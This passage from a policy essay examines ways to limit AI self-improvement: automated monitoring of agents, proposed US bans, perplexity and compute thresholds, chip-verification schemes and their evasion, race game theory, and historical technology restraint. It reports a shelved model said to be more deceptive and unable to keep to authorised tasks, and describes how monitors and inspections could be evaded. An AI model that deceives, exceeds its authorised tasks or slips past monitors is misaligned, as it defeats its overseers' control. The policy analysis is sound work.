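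People also cannot keep control by watching everything the agents do. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time, and over a billion of their decisions. A person who spent one second on each decision would need about 140 working years to review a billion. Automated monitors check the decisions instead, and they blocked about one in 47,000. At this scale, people have to exercise control by choosing the goals, deciding which models to train, and checking that the monitors work.

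Ball's rule also doesn't limit speed. If a company doubles its pace while people make every important decision, its safety testers still have half as long to examine each advance. The rule could satisfy someone who mainly fears losing control to an AI, but anyone worried about people making rushed mistakes would also want a limit on pace.

### What the bills would forbid

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of who controls it. An early summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition was narrower when they unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as an AI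 that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover an AI capable of disempowering humanity.

The earlier wording might well have covered models already on sale, which match skilled people at programming, translation and many examinations. The later wording permits more capable models, but someone still has to list the domains and choose which humans to compare the models with. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 200 kinds of work, and it beats a typical worker at 120 of them but a leading specialist at only 30. The model exceeds human performance in most domains if the standard is a typical worker, but falls far short of that if the standard is a leading specialist.

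Nobody can safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity by letting it try. Evaluators would have to test parts of that ability, such as hacking or deceiving people, and guess how those parts combine.

A company could also break a ban on capabilities without knowing it, because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. This matters because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The bill partly addresses the problem by pausing advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules and can review models. According to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

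Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Reason reported that in November he called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. In Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he describes what he wants to stop as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If "instead of humans" refers to the whole process, his description covers the fifth case above and perhaps the fourth. If it refers to any single task, his description also covers the second, where an agent writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written.

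A model that can do AI research can also fix a hospital's software, so a ban on the capacity for self-improvement would forbid a useful product because of one possible use. It would be easier to obey a ban on an activity, such as starting a large training run that no person has decided on.

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a third version, Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. Read literally, "self-improving AI" includes an agent that saves a note about a past mistake. A workable law would have to exclude such agents explicitly, probably by applying only to companies above a certain size or training runs above a certain scale.

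### Measuring the model instead

The limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would need a number that every company could report. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies could report it whether people or AI systems developed the model, so nobody would have to decide who was in control of the development.

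A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

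Pachocki published scores on OpenAI's internal code, along with the abilities that appeared at each level:

| Log-perplexity | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transform work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking mathematical results |
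| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown, though he expects further large changes |

He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they have made a specific advance in understanding or monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. After making that advance, they would set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no first limit and no date.

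The measure's biggest weakness is that it covers only pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of it. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity.

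Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a similar objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training by reward on graded tasks). That would be perverse, because a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable without changing its score.

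A model's score can be misleading because it depends on how the company divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a file is 800, counted as the sum of −log p. If the company divides the file into 1,000 tokens, the score, or error per token, is 0.80. If it uses longer tokens and needs only 900, the score is 0.89, so the model looks weaker although it predicts the file just as well. Scoring per character would fix this problem, but companies also train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief says the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS.

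Developers also can't tell in advance which perplexity score would be dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The first limit would therefore be a guess, and if it allowed too much ability, developers would find out only by reaching it. A shared score would still be useful alongside tests of finished models, and Pachocki does mention "other measurements". The score would catch the development that worries him most, in which AI systems discover much better pretraining methods, perhaps as soon as 2027.

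### Finding a hidden training run

Measuring perplexity requires access to the model, so outsiders can more easily look for the chips used for training. Frontier training takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If these three companies cooperated, governments could learn where most new chips go.

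A large data centre is also hard to conceal. Each NVIDIA H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. The site needs a high-capacity power connection and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can photograph it during construction.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adds that governments can count chips and withhold them, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Sanders tried to use this control over hardware in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Such a moratorium would be easy to police, but developers could still train anything in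 existing data centres, and it would restrict ordinary cloud computing along with AI.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data and the code.
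3. Inspectors choose some chips and ask the developer to show which run produced their fingerprints. They can repeat parts of the run to check the answer.
4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The method fails if the chips aren't on the inspectors' list or if the company can tamper with the fingerprints.

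Little of this is ready for use. Fudan University found that research groups such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology were working on verification, but that no common standards or independent inspectorate existed.

Even good inspections of training runs would miss some of the work of self-improvement. Ball points out that Anthropic's agents write software, design experiments and generate training data on inference compute, meaning chips that run finished models. Customers' questions are answered on the same kind of chip, so an inspector who saw 10,000 busy chips couldn't tell from the outside whether the models on them were serving customers or designing the next Claude. Algorithmic discoveries are even harder to find because they can fit in a short document.

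Military secrecy is another obstacle to enforcing a limit. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Fudan University expects more frontier research to move into places that foreign inspectors can't enter. Almost no start-ups, universities or open-source groups have the chips for frontier training, which weakens Fudan's other argument, that a pause could never cover the thousands of them.

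### Why a fixed threshold stops working

A law can refer to computing power directly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and it places extra duties on developers of such models. A threshold like this is simple to state, and a developer can work out before training whether it will apply.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the same result. If the amount halves each year, a training run that needs 100 units today will need 50 in a year, 25 in two years, and about 3 in five years. A law that covered only runs of 100 units or more would then miss a model as capable as the one that needs 100 units today.

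The computing power needed for a given performance may halve faster than once a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The table shows how many chips a run that takes 100,000 today would need at different rates of halving.

| Time for the requirement to halve | Computing power needed after five years | Chips needed |
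|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1% of today's | About 3,100 |
| 8 months | 0.55% | About 550 |
| 6 months | 0.1% | About 100 |

In the first row, the power supply falls from 140 megawatts to a little over 4, roughly what a large hospital uses. In the last row, the chips would fit in a room. Actual savings may be smaller for minor developers, since some new methods help mainly in very large runs, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret.

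Self-improvement would speed up the erosion. If AI systems doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, the halving time would fall from twelve months to six, and the computing power required after five years would be about thirty times lower than legislators had planned for. This may have already begun. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, speaking personally, thinks that more efficient use of computing power accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. He therefore prefers a perplexity limit to a compute limit, because a model's score doesn't depend on how many chips produced it.

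Regulators can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and the European Commission has the power to adjust the one in the AI Act. But if the threshold halved every year, after five years the rule would cover runs 32 times smaller than before, including many by universities and ordinary businesses. Regulators don't need to lower it if they only want to watch whichever models are the most capable. It can then stay high or even rise, because the leading developers will keep using more chips. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, the threshold has to fall and there are more people to inspect each year, so the limit works for a number of years and then becomes unenforceable.

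### When two developers would both hold back

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race towards self-improving AI or hold back. The numbers below represent how good an outcome is for each developer.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8 each | A 0, B 12 |
| **A races** | A 12, B 0 | 5 each |

The choice between racing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI. Each side does better by racing, getting 12 instead of 8 if the other holds back and 5 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 5 each, though they would get 8 each if both held back. Vinge had this kind of situation in mind when he dismissed bans.

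Now suppose they sign an agreement. A developer that cheats is caught with probability d and then suffers a penalty P. Cheating while the other holds back is now worth 12 − dP on average, so holding back is better when

dP > 12 − 8 = 4.

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch more than 40% of cheats if the penalty is 10, or more than 20% if it is 20. If the penalty is below 4, even perfect detection won't be enough.

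Trust still matters near this limit. If dP is 4.5 and A expects B to cheat, A gets 0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back, so both might race because each suspects the other will. Once dP is above 5, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

Repeated inspections make deterrence much stronger. If each monthly check has only a 10% chance of finding a secret programme, a programme that takes six months has a 47% chance of being found. With a penalty of 10, the expected penalty dP is 1 for one check and 4.7 for six. False alarms weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability f, holding back carries an expected penalty of fP, and the condition becomes (d − f)P > 4. A vague definition raises f, because nobody can be sure of staying within the rule.

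Courts can impose the penalty within a country, but between countries the main penalty may be that the agreement ends. Suppose the numbers in the table are for one year. A developer that cheats gains 4 in the first year, but if the other side finds out and starts racing too, both get 5 a year from then on instead of 8. After two more years, the cheater has lost more than it gained. Such an agreement can hold without a world court, as long as both sides expect it to last and a year's lead isn't decisive.

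The best argument against relying on enforcement is that a year's lead could be decisive, as many people in the field think. If winning the race were worth 100 instead of 12, the gain from cheating would be 92. A penalty of 100 would then deter cheating only if the chance of detection were at least 92%, and detection would have to come before the winner became too powerful to punish.

However, a developer that expects such a prize from self-improvement should also consider the danger. With the original numbers, suppose racing alone brings a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which the racer loses 100. Racing is then worth 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 100 = 6.4, which is less than the 8 from holding back. The developer would keep the agreement without inspections if it trusted the other side. Agreement about the risk can therefore replace some enforcement, and a government that dismisses the risk is the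 hardest to deter.

### Where governments stand

The United States has chosen to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a two-page accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The accord says developers of frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that oversees all three, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

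The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and meet minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. In the game, the auditors could raise d, but P is still close to zero. The published terms cover how models behave and don't limit how much of the research AI may do.

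Trump opposes international control of AI. He told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

The day before that speech, 22 political leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated. It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, shared reports of serious incidents, and common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*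 (2026).

The leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia signed the statement, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The statement is nonbinding, sets no thresholds and includes no call to slow down. The proposed institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a limit, but it would have no stated power to stop the model.

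China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, so it isn't opposed to international bodies as such. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety. Those talks matter more for self-improvement than the statement does, because the two countries are home to nearly all the leading developers. Neither government has accepted a limit that the other could inspect.

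Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed the September statement. The European Union's AI Act goes further than any other law, but it doesn't forbid self-improvement. Its preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce such risks if they want to sell in Europe.

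Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks this law is a better tool than a new treaty. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while Europe and the United States could already use existing AI and computer-crime laws against the companies. He expects that reckless development would end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. This is an argument for raising P where courts already exist. Such enforcement would deter American companies more than Chinese ones, and it would deter only conduct that present laws cover. They cover hacking into Hugging Face, but not letting an AI design its successor.

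### What a limit could reach

No limit could realistically stop agents on private computers from editing their own instructions, memory and tools. A government could at most require the sellers of popular agents to build in restrictions, and users of open-source agents could remove them. Nor could a limit realistically stop the retraining of a model with a few billion weights on a single rented chip.

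Retraining a larger open-weight model is easier to police, because most people who do it have to rent a cluster. The rental companies could check who their customers are and report big jobs, much as banks report large cash deposits. Customers could split a job between several companies, though this makes training slower and more expensive. Enforcement would catch careless users and some determined ones, but fewer each year as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed.

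For now, a limit on training frontier models would be easy to enforce. Governments know which companies can train them and roughly where their chips are, and a rule that a named person must approve each large run would be simple to check. A limit on the research that precedes a run would be harder to enforce. Finding out whether people or AI systems chose the direction of that research requires inspectors inside the company who can read its records and question its staff. The auditors that the American companies have promised to hire could do this if somebody gave them the task.

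No limit can apply directly to changes in a system's goals, because nobody can read the goals in its weights. The law can require behavioural tests of each new model and forbid the release of any that fails. It can also forbid companies to publish the weights of a model that could do most AI research by itself. A few identifiable people decide whether to publish, and publication happens in public. Once the weights are published, no later limit could recall the copies.

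## What past restraint on technology shows

Even a well-drafted limit on self-modification fails if people won't keep it. But governments and scientists have held back several useful technologies, some for decades, so many who call self-modification unstoppable are wrong to assume that nobody holds back a useful technology for long. The lesson for AI depends on why restraint succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

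### Joy and Kurzweil

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired magazine that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were becoming too dangerous to pursue without limits. All three might produce things that copy themselves, so the effects of one accident or crime could spread around the world. He thought defences would arrive too late or be as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some lines of research. His model was the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so the United States was safer if it didn't invent them.

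Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared many of Joy's fears but thought that giving up whole fields was unworkable. Nanotechnology, for example, resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, so there was no single project to cancel. He argued that any company or country that gave up the work would commit "economic suicide", and patients would lose treatments that depended on the same research. Work would continue underground, and only the least responsible people would have the expertise. A harsher reply to Joy on Kurzweil's website, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

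Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad relinquishment should be. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying machines would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. Bengio's proposed ban on fully autonomous self-improvement is closer in breadth to what Kurzweil accepted than to what he rejected, because it would not restrict most AI research.

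Kurzweil expected self-replicating nanobots to be at least one decade away, and probably more than two. Twenty-six years later nobody has built one, though no ban stopped them. A technology can remain unbuilt because it is hard to build, so its absence alone is not evidence of restraint.

### How common restraint is

Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI argues that restraint on technology is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that the economic forces driving a technology can be surprisingly weak even where nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928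 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Some of Grace's examples weaken the case for restraint. France banned fracking, but American companies used it to make the United States the world's largest producer of oil and gas, as Vinge would have predicted. The strep A ban shows that restraint is possible, but it is a poor argument for restraint. Still, Grace is right that a technology's value doesn't guarantee that people will develop it quickly.

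In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects more examples of restraint. One is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Another is radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even after an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. His survey includes about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further study. He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and mostly forget the ones that were never built. When a government drops a project, people also tend to assume afterwards that it would never have worked.

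Nuclear-powered aircraft are on Maas's list of abandoned technologies, but they were expensive as well as dangerous, and missiles could do much of their job. A long list of abandoned projects is only weak evidence that people can give up something they badly want.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) adds space weapons and human bioengineering to the list of technologies that governments have limited. Aguirre notes that no army has created genetically engineered supersoldiers, though this is probably possible. But he concedes that armies held back by choice, and that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

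### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so a dangerous new strain might spread. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them.

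Everyone complied with the July 1974 call to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, according to Berg (2004) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and agreed to resume the work under strict safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. Private companies followed them voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

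A scientist who broke the rules could hope to make a discovery first and perhaps profit from it. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes the breach as inadvertent. The researchers learned of it on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. They repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that by October other scientists were asking how the group had finished so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer.

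Biologists could catch one another because a scientist gets credit for a discovery only by publishing it, and competitors know roughly how long the work should take. An AI company that secretly let its models run its research would benefit without publishing anything.

Berg says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The pause therefore turned out to be unnecessary, but it also did little harm. He doubts that the same approach would work for disputes where people have strong economic interests or deep ethical disagreements. In 1974 the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form, but AI companies are well past that stage.

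### Cloning and edited babies

Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human cloning, though the United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the almost thirty years since. Breaking these bans would bring little benefit, because cloning a person serves no obvious medical need and most people find the idea repellent.

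Germline editing is more tempting because it might spare a family a genetic disease. It changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. By the 1990s Germany had made germline changes a crime, while American reviewers declined to consider proposals for the time being. The gene-editing tool CRISPR later made such changes much easier, and in 2015 a group of scientists called for a voluntary ban. Some of them had also led the call for the 1974 pause, according to *Trust in Science*.

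The voluntary ban held for about three and a half years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, but he wanted recognition, which he couldn't get without revealing his work. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

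The rule against heritable human gene editing survived He Jiankui's experiments because they produced only three children and governments had time to respond. A ban on self-improving AI might not survive its first serious breach if the resulting system could improve itself faster than anyone could react.

Kurzweil's warning about driving work underground finds some support in the history of in vitro fertilisation. From 1980 the American government couldn't fund research on it, because its own rules required approval from a board that no longer existed. Cook-Deegan describes how the research continued in private clinics, where the government could do little to influence or even monitor it. This is a good argument against withdrawing public money while leaving private work alone, but a weaker one against a ban that applies to everyone.

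### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states and no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They call the treaty a remarkable achievement, but they don't mention the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

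Hiding the programme was fairly easy. The treaty provides for no inspections, and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons factory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

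One of the main parties to the ban on biological weapons never complied with it. The United States complied anyway, partly because it had nuclear weapons and expected biological ones to add little. Joy was right that a country can give up a weapon on its own without disaster, but his example doesn't show that its rivals will give it up too.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids all its members except the five countries that already had nuclear weapons to acquire them. The temptation to cheat is strong, because few governments would dare to invade a nuclear-armed state. But cheating is hard to hide. Making the enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants, and instruments around the world can detect a test explosion.

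In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine. Maas estimates that governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections explain only part of this restraint. American promises of protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less need for bombs of their own.

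India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in 2006. Nuclear weapons did spread, as critics of relinquishment can fairly say, but to far fewer countries than well-informed people expected.

The treaty did much less to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union. The world's stockpile, nearly all of it theirs, kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A similar agreement on AI might keep new countries from building frontier models while the leading companies went on to automate their own research.

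### Why AI may be harder to hold back

| Restraint | Gain from cheating | Visibility of cheating | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Scientific credit, perhaps profit | High, once results appeared | About seven months | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| Human cloning | Small | Moderate | Almost 30 years so far | Nothing yet |
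| Germline editing | Fame, possible medical benefit | Low until someone claimed credit | About 3.5 years after the 2015 call | One scientist working in secret |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | Low | Never, in the Soviet Union | Secrecy, with no inspections |
| Nuclear weapons for new states | Very large | High | Since 1970, for most countries | Countries that stayed out or left |

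Five cases are too few to establish a rule. But the nuclear treaty suggests that restraint can last even when countries have much to gain by breaking it, if others can see cheating, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly restraint can fail when they can't. A cap on large training runs would be more like the nuclear treaty, since data centres are about as hard to hide as enrichment plants. Breaches of a limit on how much of the research AI systems may do would be harder to detect, as with the biological weapons treaty, because the prohibited work looks so much like permitted work.

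Profit makes AI harder to restrain than any of these technologies. Cancelling a bomb programme saves a government money, but an AI company that cancels a model loses customers to its competitors. Maas lists conditions that seem to have helped restraint in the past: a long and uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

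But companies sometimes accept limits that reduce their profits. Drug companies in the United States spend years on trials before they may sell a new medicine, even though each month of delay can be very expensive. They comply because the government controls access to a market they need. Controlling market access would work less well for AI self-improvement, since a developer can use a new model to help build the next one before anyone sells it.

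AI also has more military uses than cloning, and they are harder to separate from civilian ones. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find flaws in an enemy's software, so a government that gave up the military advantage might have to give up much of the commercial benefit too.

Copying is a more mixed problem, since software is easy to copy but advanced chips are not. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because an existing technology gives imitators a design to follow and proof that it is useful. If so, restraint has the best chance before anyone builds an AI that can develop its own successors, which no one has done yet.

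Grace would question whether such an AI is valuable. If it would probably destroy its makers, they have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine, and no economic incentive to do so. This is correct, but it only restrains makers who believe the AI would probably destroy them, and many don't.

### What AI companies have done so far

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies didn't act quickly, but no government did, and no leading company announced one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later.

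The biologists of 1974 had asked for something much easier. They asked scientists to pause two kinds of experiment, including work of their own. The 2023 letter asked competing companies to stop improving their main product, and most of its signers didn't run those companies.

Anthropic made its own promise later in 2023, to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, about two and a half years later, without ever having announced a pause under them. A company can easily promise to stop alone while stopping seems unlikely, but the promise becomes harder to keep as its models become more valuable and rivals get closer.

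In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

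This was restraint in the middle of a race, but it was also partly ordinary quality control, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Withholding one model from the public hadn't stopped the company from developing the next, and Anthropic's later training delay didn't stop the rest of its research. Companies have so far shown that they will hold back alone for weeks or months, but these episodes don't show what they would do under a rule that also bound their rivals.

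### When predicting a race helps to cause one

Aguirre calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who argue that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has real effects. If every developer expects the others to build self-improving AI, each has a reason to build it first.

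Mistaken beliefs about rivals made it easier to continue two past weapons programmes, though they were not the only cause. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely for fear of a German bomb, but Germany had given up serious attempts to build one by 1942. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their sites in 1991 and found none.

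A prediction can't always have this effect. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. Each puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose a country values a surviving world at 10 if it leads, 4 if its rival leads and 7 if they share power, and values extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

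| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| **Rush** | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | (5 + 1.6)/2 = 3.3 |

Each country does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other. If q is the chance that the rival rushes, holding back is worth 6.3 − 4.7q and rushing is worth 5 − 1.7q, so rushing is better when q is above about 43%. A forecast that raises a government's estimate of q from 30% to 60% can therefore start a race neither side wanted.

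A prediction about rivals can be self-fulfilling only when the danger seems serious enough to make peace attractive but not so great that joining a race is worse than staying out. A country that thought its own rush carried only a 20% risk of extinction would value rushing alone at 8, so it would rush even if it fully trusted its rival. If it thought two simultaneous rushes carried a 90% risk, joining the race would be worth only 0.7 to it, compared with 1.6 for staying out, so it would stay out even if it expected its rival to rush.

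A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's warning about a world full of nuclear powers helped build support for the treaty that kept it from coming true. Cook-Deegan recalls that in the spring of 1977, people in Washington considered a law on recombinant DNA inevitable and argued only about its contents. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills in all, but none became law.

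The effect also depends on who believes the prediction and what they can do about it. An American president who is sure that China will never agree to a limit may not offer one, so nobody finds out whether China would have accepted. A blogger who makes the same prediction has little influence on either government. False optimism is dangerous too, because a country that holds back while trusting a rival that is already racing gets 1.6, the worst result in the table. A country therefore needs evidence about what its rival is doing as well as a willingness to cooperate.

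## Whether intended behaviour lasts when AI systems change themselves or build successors

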